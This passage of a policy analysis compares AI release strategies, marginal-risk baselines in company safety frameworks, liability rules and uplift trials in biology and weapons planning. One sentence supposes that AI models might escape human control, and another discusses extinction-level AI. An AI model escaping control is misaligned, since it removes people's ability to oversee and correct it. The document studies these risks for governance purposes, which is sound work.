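At the baseline, the best policy is a defender-first window of 1.72 years, which scores −1.067. Immediate open weights with safeguards are close behind at −1.112, followed by controlled access at −1.459 and minimally restricted weights at −1.955. Commey warns against treating 1.72 years as a recommendation because it is so close to two years, the longest window allowed in the analysis.

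Commey then tried 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs. Open weights with safeguards were best in 43.6% of them, a defender-first window in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and minimally restricted weights in 6.8%. As in robust decision making, these shares are not probabilities, because they depend on which values the analyst includes. Controlled access was best in only 7.7% of combinations when the inputs had narrower ranges, but in 32.3% when they had wider ranges, almost as often as open weights with safeguards (33.4%).

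It is more useful to see which inputs change the winner:

| As this input goes from its lowest to its highest quarter | Share won by controlled access |
|---|---|
| Attackers find substitutes faster | 25.3% → 12.9% |
| Opportunists do more harm | 2.5% → 38.2% |
| Wider access brings larger benefits | 31.5% → 6.5% |

How quickly sophisticated attackers find substitutes changes the result less than the other two inputs do, although most arguments about whether withholding a model is futile focus on it. Safeguards also matter, even though experts can remove them. In the baseline, they deter 62% of opportunistic misuse but make defensive work 13% less effective.

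A policy that is often the best option may be only slightly better than the alternatives. In 118 of the 642 combinations where a defender-first window was best, its lead was less than 0.01, a near tie.

### Testing the window

Defenders with early access still have to turn it into protection. In Commey's model they do this at a rate μ, and a window of length τ succeeds only if they finish before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. Writing λ for the attackers' rate, the chance of success is

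μ/(μ + λ) · (1 − e^(−(μ+λ)τ)).

The fraction is the chance that defenders would beat the attackers if the window never closed. The part in brackets is the chance that either side finishes before the window closes. If defenders are slow and attackers are fast, a long window helps little. With μ = 0.5 and λ = 4 a year, defenders succeed 11% of the time with a one-year window and 11.1% with an endless one.

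This provides a way to test the 168-day window from Landolt and colleagues' game. Commey's baseline has μ = 2.5 and λ = 0.95 a year. With those values:

| Window | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 84 days | 0.40 |
| 168 days | 0.58 |
| 1 year | 0.70 |
| Endless | 0.72 |

In the 168-day case, there is a 22% chance that attackers find a substitute before defenders finish, and a 20% chance that the window closes before either happens. Combining Commey's rates with Landolt and colleagues' game is only illustrative, because the rates are assumptions and a partly installed patch already helps in the game. For the latter reason, one can't multiply the game's welfare gain by 0.58, the chance that defenders finish first. But the combination shows how much depends on the assumption that attackers stay a generation behind for the whole window.

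The two models agree more closely on defenders. In the game, a defender with Mythos Preview takes about 10 weeks on average to ship a patch for a single flaw, and users take another nine to install it. Commey's μ implies an average of about 21 weeks. The models therefore disagree mainly about attackers, and one later release gives some reason to side with Commey. Z.AI's open model GLM-5.3 had comparable attack abilities five months after Mythos Preview, about two weeks before the end of a 168-day window. If five months were the average wait, λ would be 2.4, and the chance of success would fall to 0.46. However, one release can't establish an average, and some attackers may have obtained similar abilities elsewhere sooner.

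Landolt and colleagues' game also includes two risks that Commey's model omits: shipping a patch gives attackers a clue to the flaw, and users remain exposed until they install it. In Commey's model, protection arrives all at once and reveals nothing to attackers, which makes a successful window look safer than it is.

### Whether defenders use the time

*Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) models a bank and an attacker who both search the bank's software for unknown flaws. The bank repairs the flaws it finds, but the attacker needs to find only one. Giving defenders access first gives the bank time to make repairs. That head start helps little if the bank doesn't use it, and liability for harm gives the bank a reason to do so.

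More liability isn't always better. A bank that faces the full cost of a breach searches harder for flaws, but the attacker expects this and rushes to attack before the bank can repair them. The extra defence can then cost more than the harm it prevents. During the window, the attacker doesn't yet have the AI model, so high liability is less likely to set off such a race. In the theoretical model, the best level of liability therefore stays the same or rises as the window gets longer. When the bank's initial exposure is low, full liability is best if the window is long enough.

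A regulator therefore has to choose liability and the length of the window together, just as it has to choose access and safeguards together. If wider access to the model is very valuable, the best combination may be a shorter window and weaker liability. Gans also finds that when AI makes searching more productive for both sides, staged access becomes the best policy in more circumstances, but the best window doesn't necessarily get longer.

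### Several developers and one mistake

Suppose that five developers have comparable models, and that releasing any one of them would do net harm of 10. Each developer estimates the net benefit of releasing its model, with an error that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, and releases if the estimate is above zero. A single developer has a 16% chance of releasing by mistake. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of the five does so is 58%, and with ten developers it is 82%.

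The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse. When any member of a group can act alone, the most optimistic member decides for everyone. In a large group that member is probably mistaken, even if nobody is reckless or selfish.

Each developer can correct for the curse by requiring a higher estimate before it releases. If all five release only when their estimate is above 8, the chance of a harmful release falls from 58% to 17%. If release would in fact do net good of 10, at least one of the five would still go ahead 99% of the time.

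The curse is most severe when harms overlap, because a single release then causes all the damage. It is weaker when the developers' errors are similar, for example because they all rely on the same tests. If they all made the same error, the chance would stay at 16% however many developers there were. The curse also matters less for hosted access, which a developer can withdraw.

In the two-period example, overlapping harms also gave the developer a reason to publish if a rival was likely to do so anyway. The unilateralist's curse is a reason to look first at why the rival hasn't published. If four competent developers are holding back comparable models, that is some evidence that a fifth who wants to release has overestimated the value of release. The evidence is weaker if their reasons are commercial.

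### Racing to release

Developers may release too early even when they all understand the risks. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) models two companies whose systems improve with time. The first to release gets a larger share of the market, so neither waits for the best moment, because its rival could release just before it does. Qi labels the paper preliminary and incomplete, but the basic mechanism is well established in economics.

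Qi's formulas show how much a rival can hasten release and increase harm. Suppose a system's quality after t years is 1 − e^(−t), both companies discount the future at 10% a year, and the first to release gets 60% of the market. A company without rivals would wait 2.4 years, until quality reached 0.91. With a rival, one of the two companies is willing to release first after about 0.7 years, when quality is 0.51. In Qi's example, harm is the square of the gap between quality and 1, so it rises from 0.01 to 0.24.

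A minimum quality standard can solve the problem in this model, because it removes the reward for releasing a worse system sooner. A compulsory waiting period makes things worse, because companies announce earlier that they are ready in order to keep their place in the race. Qi assumes that a company must stop improving its system once it makes this announcement, so after the wait companies release a worse system on the same date as before.

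This result doesn't necessarily contradict the case for a defender-first window, because the two models address different questions. Qi assumes that better systems do less harm. A more reliable system may do less harm, but an AI model that is better at finding software flaws can be more dangerous if attackers use it. Qi's model also has no attackers or defenders, so it leaves out any patching during the waiting period. A regulator could avoid Qi's result by letting companies keep improving their safeguards during the wait, though it would then have to test the final version again.

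### Forecasting a rival's decision

The race model assumes that each company knows what the other wants and knows that the other knows it. *Computational adversarial risk analysis for general security games* (2025) points out that opponents in security often lack such common knowledge because they hide information and even spread false information. Adversarial risk analysis avoids the assumption by advising only one side. The analyst sets probabilities on what the opponent wants, believes and can do, then solves the opponent's decision problem. This gives a probability for each action the opponent might take, as Banks, Gallego and colleagues explain in *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)*.

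*An adversarial risk analysis framework for software release decision support* (Soyer, Ruggeri and colleagues) applies the method to a developer deciding when to release an AI system. The developer doesn't know how many faults remain and has to allow for competitors and buyers. *Supporting product launching decisions with adversarial risk analysis* (Arce, Das and Ríos Insua, 2025) extends the method to several competitors, many buyers, and joint decisions about timing, price and quality. It suggests that a company with no better information model its rival by starting from the company's own costs and preferences and adding some uncertainty.

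The two-period example shows how this could work for open weights. The developer's decision depended on the probability r that a rival would publish first, and with overlapping harms, waiting stopped being worthwhile once r reached 0.29. Suppose the rival faces the same payoffs, but the developer doesn't know whether the rival puts the chance of the bad state at 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%, or how much it cares about harm to the public, from not at all to fully. If the developer treats all of these possibilities as equally likely and works out what the rival would do in each case, r comes to about 0.77. That is above 0.29, so the developer should publish now.

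The example also shows that the method can give each company the right advice for its forecast and still lead to a bad result for everyone. If the rival makes the same calculation about the developer, both will publish, although each would have gained if both had waited. The analyst can also ask what the rival expects the developer to do, but this only makes the rival look more likely to publish. A promise to wait that both companies could check would help more than a better forecast.

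### Interactions the models leave out

Each model lets some people respond and treats the behaviour of others as given:

| Model | Who responds | What stays fixed or is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Landolt and colleagues | Attacker and defender, to each other and to the window | Other sources of capability, rival developers, differences between defenders |
| Commey | Attackers and defenders, in how hard they look for substitutes | Reactions to each other's efforts, rivals' reactions to the release |
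| Qi | Two developers, to each other | Attackers and defenders |
| Arce and colleagues | Buyers and rival companies, as one company forecasts them | Harm to people who don't buy the product |

None of these models includes both a race between developers and a race between attackers and defenders, though each race can affect the other. Commey counts rivals' releases among the attackers' sources, but assumes their rate doesn't depend on what the developer does. A rival might see a defender-first window as a chance to win customers and publish its own weights early. If that doubled λ from 0.95 to 1.9, the chance that a 168-day window succeeds would fall from 0.58 to 0.49. A developer that ignored this effect of its own policy would overestimate the protection the window gives.

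The models also add up some harms that may interact. In Landolt and colleagues' game, an attack on one flaw does the same damage no matter how many other flaws are under attack. Commey makes harm convex in the gap between sophisticated attackers and defenders, but adds the harm from opportunistic misuse separately. If opportunists keep all the incident responders busy, sophisticated attacks will do more damage than either model predicts. Neither accounts for an attacker who combines the newly released AI model with one that is already available.

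Both models also have the developer commit to the length of the window in advance, with no chance to learn along the way. Commey recommends tying the length to milestones such as tested patches, and the window formula can be used to estimate how much that could help. If the developer kept the window open until either defenders had finished or attackers had found a substitute, it would last 106 days on average at the baseline rates, rather than 168, and defenders would finish first 72% of the time instead of 58%. But the developer would have to know when attackers had found a substitute, which attackers have good reason to hide.

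## How company policies and laws compare a release with what others have released

To measure marginal risk, an analyst has to decide what the world would be like without the release, and that decision can determine whether a model counts as dangerous. Developers now make this decision in their safety policies, and lawmakers have begun to make it in rules for the industry.

### Four baselines for one model

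Suppose that 1% of amateur groups attempting a certain attack would succeed without AI, 2% with the best models of 2023, 6% with a company's previous model and 9% with a rival's current one. The company's new model would raise the rate to 10%.

| Baseline | Success rate | Risk the new model adds |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1% | 9 points |
| Models of 2023 | 2% | 8 points |
| The company's previous model | 6% | 4 points |
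| The rival's model | 9% | 1 point |

The company could truthfully report any of these figures. The first two baselines are fixed, so they show how far AI as a whole has raised the danger. In OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, a model reaches the second of three tiers for biological and chemical weapons if it gives novices meaningful help beyond what they could get from the tools of 2021. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the test is whether a well-resourced team could use a model in place of one of the few hundred specialists the team would need to develop a new weapon if the best AI available were that of 2023.

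The other two baselines, the company's previous model and a rival's model, change with every release. Comparing a new model with the company's previous one shows what the upgrade changes, while comparing it with a rival's shows what it could add to what is already available.

It may be that none of the four is right for a release decision, which depends on what people would use instead. If half of these groups would otherwise use the rival's model and the other half would use no AI, 5% of all the groups would succeed without the release, so the release raises the success rate by 5 percentage points.

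### The case for marginal risk, and how the total can grow

People can agree on the facts and still disagree about the danger if they don't state a baseline. Kapoor and colleagues applied their procedure for assessing marginal risk to seven studies of how people could misuse open models, and found the analysis incomplete in six. Those six studies had not established an increase in risk, but this doesn't show that the risks were small. The procedure also applies to claims that restriction is safer, so anyone comparing open weights with hosted access has to check how well the safeguards on hosted models work.

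Marginal risk is also easier to measure than total risk, because catastrophes are rare and nobody has good data on them. But Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure can't account for dangers nobody has thought of and doesn't make developers coordinate.

Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, warn that when a baseline includes the riskiest models already available, each new model can look safe by comparison while the total risk becomes unacceptable. For example, suppose every company accepts a release that adds no more than 3 points of risk to its baseline, and each new model adds 2 points to the riskiest existing one. If the baseline is the riskiest existing model, every release passes, and ten releases add 20 points in total. With a fixed baseline, the second release would fail because it brings the total to 4 points.

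A fixed baseline can mislead in the other direction, by overstating the effect of a release. If a rival's open weights have already raised the risk by 20 points, a model that only duplicates them also scores 20, even though withholding it would not reduce the risk. A developer therefore needs a fixed baseline to judge whether the total risk is acceptable and a current one to see what its own decision would change. Alaga and Chen found that developers' policies were inconsistent about which baseline they used. They recommend that developers name their baseline and prepare to reduce the total risk before it becomes unacceptable.

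The framework by Tse and colleagues bases the amount of testing an open model gets on how it compares with the best closed models. Open models that exceed the best closed ones get the most intensive tests and an outside audit, those at the same level get standard tests, and those well below it get lighter checks. As closed models improve, a new open model with the same abilities will need less testing. That makes sense if its harms overlap with those of existing models, but even a small addition to those harms can matter. Tse and colleagues accept that small increases can build up over many releases, so they recommend reviewing the thresholds periodically.

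### What companies wrote about their rivals

Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, reviewed the 13 safety frameworks that AI developers had published by October 2025. They work at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research nonprofit in London. At least six of the frameworks referred, openly or by implication, to risk relative to competitors' models:

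| Company | Role of other companies' models in its framework |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | May lower safeguards if a rival passes a danger threshold, or is about to, without equivalent measures; must then press the US government to act |
| OpenAI | May lower safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable ones, subject to conditions |
| Google DeepMind | May relax security for a model no more capable than public models with weaker security |
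| Meta | Counts a risk as critical only if the model would "uniquely enable" the threat |
| Microsoft | Compares a model with other available tools, including open weights |
| Amazon | Compares a model with public research and existing tools, which might include other models |

Meta's test shows the problem with overlapping harms most clearly. Suppose two companies each have a model that would make the same attack possible. Neither model uniquely enables the attack, so neither is critical, although withdrawing both would prevent it. (Williams and colleagues found it unclear how Meta applies the test in practice.)

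The companies argue that strict safeguards on one model achieve little if people can do the same damage with another. Safeguards also take money and time, which may put a careful company at a disadvantage, though none of the frameworks gives that as a reason. Other industries rarely accept such arguments. As Williams and colleagues point out, an airline could hardly ask a regulator for looser safety rules because a competitor's planes had killed more people. European transport regulation requires a new system to be at least as safe as the state of the art, whereas the competitor clauses let a company lower its safeguards towards those of the least safe competitor.

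A company that wants to use such a clause has to establish how capable the rival's model is, how good that model's safeguards are, and whether lowering its own safeguards would raise the total risk. It may struggle to establish how capable even its own models are. For example, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections while it was still working out whether the model needed them. Rivals may also exaggerate what their models can do or keep some of their safeguards secret.

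Companies cut their own safeguards when they overestimate how capable a rival's model is or underestimate the rival's safeguards. As with the unilateralist's curse, one company's mistake is enough for the others to cut theirs too, because they can then point to a rival whose safeguards really are weaker.

OpenAI's conditions limit how far safeguards can fall. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* commits the company to first confirming that the risks have changed and announcing any adjustment publicly. OpenAI would lower safeguards only if this did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and would keep them more protective than the rival's. If every company followed this last rule, safeguards could fall towards those of the least careful developer but not below them. A rule requiring only roughly equivalent safeguards would provide no such floor, because each company could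 set its safeguards slightly below those of the company before it.

### When weaker safeguards leave misuse unchanged

Williams and colleagues identify three conditions that must hold if a company is to match a rival's weaker safeguards without increasing misuse:

- bad actors know about the rival's model (awareness);
- they can move to it easily (low switching costs);
- using both models together gives them no extra help (no complementarities).

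Suppose 100 groups want to carry out an attack. Each has a 10% chance of success with a capable model that doesn't refuse, and a 1% chance without one. A rival developer has already released such a model. Sixty of the groups know about it, and 50 of those can get it running. The expected number of successful attacks is 50 × 10% + 50 × 1% = 5.5.

Now a better-known company matches the existing safety standard by removing the safeguards from its own equally capable model, which anyone can use through a website. All 100 groups then have a 10% chance of carrying out an attack, so the expected number of attacks doubles from 5 to 10. If the 50 groups that have both models can raise their chance to 12% by combining them, the expected number rises to 11.

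Williams and colleagues call the awareness condition questionable, because the public may not know what a model can do and some bad actors will use the most famous one. The condition is probably safer to assume for professional criminals, who have good reason to find out which models are easiest to misuse.

Switching between models is probably easy in most cases, according to the review, but moving from a hosted model to an open one may take hardware and skill. Users need less of both once someone puts an altered version of the open model online for others to use.

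The third condition is the least likely to hold. Experiments have shown that attackers can combine two models to do things that neither would do alone, but they haven't shown how often real attackers would gain much from this.

Together the conditions come closest to holding for skilled attackers choosing between very similar models, and are least likely to hold for opportunists, who depend on whatever is easy to find. In Commey's model of withholding, the best policy depended more on the harm opportunists do than on how quickly sophisticated attackers found substitutes. A company can't justify weaker safeguards just by showing that experts already have an alternative.

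The conditions also apply only to deliberate misuse. If a chatbot sometimes gives dangerous medical advice, the harm grows with the number of people who use it, and an equally bad chatbot from another company doesn't reduce that harm. The risk of losing control of a model may be close to additive too. If each of two models has an independent 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one does is 1.99%.

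### What changed in 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. That commitment was weakened by an exception Anthropic could use if its rivals were careless. The first version of the policy, in 2023, allowed exceptions only in an extreme emergency and in consultation with governments, but an October 2024 revision made the exception much broader.

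Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, released in February 2026, dropped the implied promise to pause. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that Anthropic used to start with strict requirements for future models, which it could relax if rivals did not match them, but now starts with looser requirements and tightens them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic did not lower its existing safeguards, but security strong enough to stop governments from stealing its model weights became a recommendation.

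Version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026, keeps this structure. Most of its commitments about competitors concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that could fully automate or dramatically accelerate AI research:

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it keeps a significant lead.
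- If all competitors with such models can make a strong case of this kind, it will match or exceed their overall level of safety, and delay if necessary.
- If a competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

This leaves out the case where several companies are close together and one of them is careless. The second commitment no longer applies if even one company is careless. If five competitors each have an independent 80% chance of making a strong safety case, there is only a 33% chance that all five do. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations but does not promise to.

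The new policy also has stricter procedures for arguments about marginal risk. If Anthropic judges the industry's total risk to be high and justifies going ahead partly because its own contribution is small, it must publish a comparison with competitors, explain how this affected its assessment and describe the benefits of continuing. If the argument is a major factor in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that appoints some of the directors, must approve the report.

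Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, concluded that Anthropic was basically giving up on hard commitments. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post supporting the change, replies that the company could always revise its policy and had warned that it might if rivals made no similar commitments.

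Williams and Freund disliked the new version at first but came to see it more favourably. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and the old rules gave it a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold. They also worry that other companies will weaken their promises without adopting Anthropic's new public reports. Their argument for honesty is good, but an honest report that the total risk is too high reduces that risk only if someone else acts on it.

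OpenAI introduced its competitor clause in April 2025 as part of its Preparedness Framework. In May 2026, it published the *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet new legal requirements and stated that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). Both companies therefore judge some dangers against the technology of a past year, so the thresholds for those dangers stay fixed as rivals release more capable models. But both reserve some freedom to consider rivals when deciding how to respond to a model that crosses one.

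### When every developer adds only a little

Some critics reject marginal risk as an excuse. They argue that a laboratory with a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic can't defend itself by pointing to another that is equally careless. They also doubt that counting only its own share of the risk would excuse a developer. With three to ten leading developers, each one's share would be roughly a third to a tenth of the total, and a tenth of an unacceptable risk of human extinction may still be unacceptable.

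One reply is that the last developer to join may add much less than its share. Suppose three developers each have an independent 80% chance of building an AI powerful enough to kill everyone, and each has a 10% chance of making its AI safe. The first to succeed decides the outcome, because a safe AI would stop any dangerous ones that came later. The chance that at least one developer succeeds is 1 − 0.2³ = 99.2%, and 90% of that is 89.28%. The same calculation for fewer developers gives:

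| Developers | Chance that someone builds it | Chance of catastrophe | Added by the last developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 72% | 72 points |
| 2 | 96% | 86.4% | 14.4 points |
| 3 | 99.2% | 89.28% | 2.88 points |

The third developer adds only 2.88 points, far less than a third of the total. This is an extreme case of overlapping harms, because someone will almost certainly build the AI even if the third developer doesn't.

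The reply is correct about what one developer can change by dropping out alone. But the three developers are identical, so each can say that it adds only 2.88 points. Those contributions sum to 8.64 points, so no developer accepts responsibility for more than 80 of the 89.28 points in total. If all three agreed to stop, they would remove the entire total. Such an agreement may also be easier to reach than in an ordinary race, because a developer that understood these odds would not want to build the AI even without rivals.

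The risk also depends on whether the developers' chances of success are linked. If all three need the same scientific breakthrough, so that they all succeed or all fail, the second and third add nothing to the 72% risk from the first. Competition can increase the risk that an extra developer adds. If a third developer makes everyone hurry, and the chance of making the AI safe falls from 10% to 5%, the total risk rises to 94.24%, so the third developer adds 7.84 percentage points instead of 2.88.

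The critics' simple division is nearly right when the risks are small and independent. If each developer has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, two developers create a risk of 1.99% and three a risk of 2.97%, so the third adds almost exactly a third of the total. A developer that justifies its release by saying that others are doing the same thing therefore has to show that their risks overlap.

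### How regulators can limit the total

A regulator can treat several releases as one decision. Suppose two hosted models each bring benefits of 15 and their harms overlap, so the total harm is 40 whether one or both are available. With both available, the net result is 30 − 40 = −10. Withdrawing only one would lose benefits of 15 and prevent no harm, so each developer can justify keeping its own model available. A regulator that reviewed the models one at a time would keep both for the same reason, but one that reviewed them together would withdraw both, raising the net result from −10 to 0.

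The right baseline for judging a release depends on who is deciding. A developer can treat a rival's release as fixed if it can't influence that release. A regulator with authority over both companies can't, because it decides on both releases. Open weights that are already public belong in everyone's baseline, because nobody can withdraw them.

To limit the total risk, someone has to decide how much is acceptable. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes how other industries do this. In US aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. The UK nuclear regulator considers a plant's yearly risk of killing a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

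AI companies have mostly set thresholds for what a model can do, which are easier to test than limits on risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 frameworks on 65 criteria drawn largely from older high-risk industries. The median score was 18%, and every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. The scores measure written commitments, and companies may do better or worse in practice. But a company can't show that the total risk is still acceptable if it hasn't said how much risk it would accept.

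Even a good limit on each model's risk may not control the total risk. Suppose society will accept a risk of 5 points and a regulator allows five models that add 1 point each. If every pair of models adds another 0.5 points by interacting, the ten pairs add 5 points and the total is 10. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* advises setting thresholds with a margin of safety for uncertainty. When models interact, that margin has to grow faster than the number of models, because the number of pairs does.

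Koessler and colleagues argue that regulators are the most legitimate bodies to decide how much risk is acceptable. But the researchers would use risk limits mainly to help set capability thresholds, because estimates of AI risk are still so unreliable. They also warn that a strict limit gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. An agency that relied on companies' own estimates would have this problem with every model, and the errors would add up in its estimate of total risk.

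Existing laws mostly build on policies that companies write themselves. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and Stelling and colleagues report fines of up to $1 million per violation of a developer's own framework. It is still unclear what counts as a violation. If a framework lets a company lower its safeguards when a rival does, lowering them would presumably not be a violation, and the law would then enforce the baseline the company chose.

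Developers can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing its Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which requires them to supply a framework that meets set criteria. Williams and colleagues conclude that the code appears to let a company compare its model with open ones when deciding how well to protect its weights from theft. That is reasonable, because stealing weights achieves little if the thief can download equivalent ones. They find it less clear whether a company may use the same comparison to weaken safeguards against misuse. The argument for doing so is weaker, because a hosted model with poor safeguards reaches people who would never download and run an open one.

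A threshold for single incidents can also miss large total harm from many smaller ones. OpenAI's legal framework includes risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. A thousand separate attacks costing $10 million each would cause $10 billion in losses, but none would reach the $1 billion threshold.

A law that limited the total risk from all releases would have to let an agency refuse or postpone a release that looks safe by itself. It would also need a rule for who may release models within the limit. If the limit is 5 points and each model adds 2, a first-come rule allows only two models and gives every developer a reason to hurry. Setting the same safeguards for everyone removes that reason, but the total may still exceed the limit if enough companies release models.

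### Liability when each cause is enough

Courts could also make developers pay for harm after it happens. Under the usual test of causation, a defendant's conduct caused the harm only if the harm would not have happened without it. This test fails when either of two models would have been enough to cause the harm, because removing just one of them would not have prevented it.

Williams and colleagues compare this to a worker who develops cancer after working in five asbestos mines, when exposure at any two would have been enough. Precautions at one mine would not have saved the worker, but courts in some jurisdictions would still hold each company liable. The case against an AI developer could be especially strong if it recognised a risk, adopted a safeguard and later weakened it because of a competitor, since it could no longer call the harm unforeseeable. (That might also discourage companies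 from adopting safeguards they may later want to drop.)

In the example of two hosted models, neither developer would have to pay under the usual test, so both would keep their models available. If a court instead made each pay half of the harm, or 20, even a developer that captured the full benefit of 15 would do better to withdraw its model. The other would then be liable for the whole 40 and would withdraw too, which is the result the regulator wanted.

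This works only if victims can find out which models contributed. The asbestos worker knows where he worked, but the victim of a cyberattack may never learn which model the attacker used, especially if the attacker ran open weights privately. A company also can't pay for a catastrophe that costs more than the company owns, so liability can't replace limits on the largest risks.

### Cost, capture and foreign releases

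A regulator that considers the total can still be too strict. The regulator gained by withdrawing two models because their combined benefits were only 30. If each brought benefits of 25, keeping both would be worth 50 − 40 = 10, and withdrawing them would be a mistake. A regulator that counted harms carefully but ignored benefits would often make that mistake.

Companies may also shape the rules to suit themselves. Williams and colleagues note that a company already ahead of future requirements may have more influence over how governments write them. A company that already has expensive safeguards gains if its smaller rivals have to buy them too. Anthropic recommends that third parties decide which developers must make a safety case and whether each case is good enough, while sparing smaller developers unnecessary work. That would help with both problems, provided the companies don't choose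 or pay the people judging them. An exemption for small developers is harder to justify when harms overlap, because one exempt model could provide everything the regulator had restricted in other models.

The hardest objection to answer is that other countries may release the same thing. Suppose a regulator can withhold a domestic model with benefits of 15 and harm of 40, but with probability p a foreign developer will publish open weights that would cause all the same harm anyway. Withholding then prevents expected harm of 40(1 − p), which exceeds the 15 in lost benefits if p is below 62.5%. If the foreign model would also provide 10 of the 15 in benefits, withholding sacrifices less benefit and remains worthwhile until p reaches about 83%.

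If the harms compound instead, a likely foreign release strengthens the case for withholding, as a rival's release did in the two-period example. Even if the harms overlap, withholding may leave time to give defenders access first. Anthropic argues that if careful developers stop while others continue, those with the weakest protections will set the pace. It wants countries to harmonise their rules to avoid a race to the bottom. Until they do, a national regulator can limit only the combined harm from the models it controls.

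## Controlled experiments on uplift and on interacting systems

Researchers can measure what a model adds to the baseline with an uplift trial. They give one group access to AI models, withhold it from another, and compare how well the two groups do the same tasks. If the trial is randomised, chance alone decides who gets access, so the groups should be alike in other ways on average. A difference too large to be luck is then probably due to the models.

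### What the control group can use

The control group in an uplift trial works without the model being tested, and the tools it can use instead set the baseline. If the group has only search engines, the trial measures what AI as a whole adds. To measure what one more release adds, researchers would have to give the group the models that have already been released. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends that researchers state the alternative they compared against whenever they claim an effect.

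People in a control group sometimes use AI against the rules, which makes a trial understate uplift. Suppose AI raises the success rate on a task from 20% to 40%, but a quarter of the control group uses it secretly. The control group then succeeds 25% of the time, and the measured uplift is 15 points instead of 20. Such use gets harder to prevent as AI spreads into ordinary search engines.

### Trials in biology and cybersecurity

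By early 2025, OpenAI's model o3 had outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI models. That result didn't show whether a beginner could use such a model to do laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an eight-week trial of this with 153 novices in the summer of 2025. All could use the internet, and 77 chosen at random could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests) turned off. The novices worked without instruction on five tasks that represent stages in making a virus.

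The main outcome was completing the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters to AI multiplying it by about 2.6.

There were signs of a smaller benefit. In the cell culture task, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. They had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only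 a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not make novices several times more successful at this kind of work, but it can't rule out a moderate effect.

The effect was much larger on biology tasks done at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The study had 57 participants and was only partly randomised, because ten of them alternated between working with AI and without it. The models often did better alone than the novices did with their help, so the novices were not using the models' full capabilities.

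Based on the two results, the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that AI helps more with digital analysis than with physical work. This explanation is plausible, although the studies also differ in other ways. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube more helpful than any other resource, including the AI models, presumably because it shows people what to do with their hands. If practical skill is the bottleneck, AI advice and skill are complements, and a trial on beginners could understate how much the same models help people with laboratory training.

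Amazon ran a larger study before releasing a model, but the study assessed written plans rather than practical work. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), 527 non-experts planned simulated chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. One group used the model from the start, one used only the internet, and one planned with the internet and then revised the plan with the model. Experts graded the plans without knowing who had used AI. An improvement counted as material if it was statistically significant, was at least a tenth of the grading scale, and appeared in both new and revised plans.

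Only the radiological plans met this standard, and the biological ones showed the least uplift. Amazon added safeguards, repeated the test and found that the model no longer exceeded the thresholds. In at least one of the four areas, the model had opposite effects on new and revised plans, so what a model adds can depend on how much the user has already done without it.

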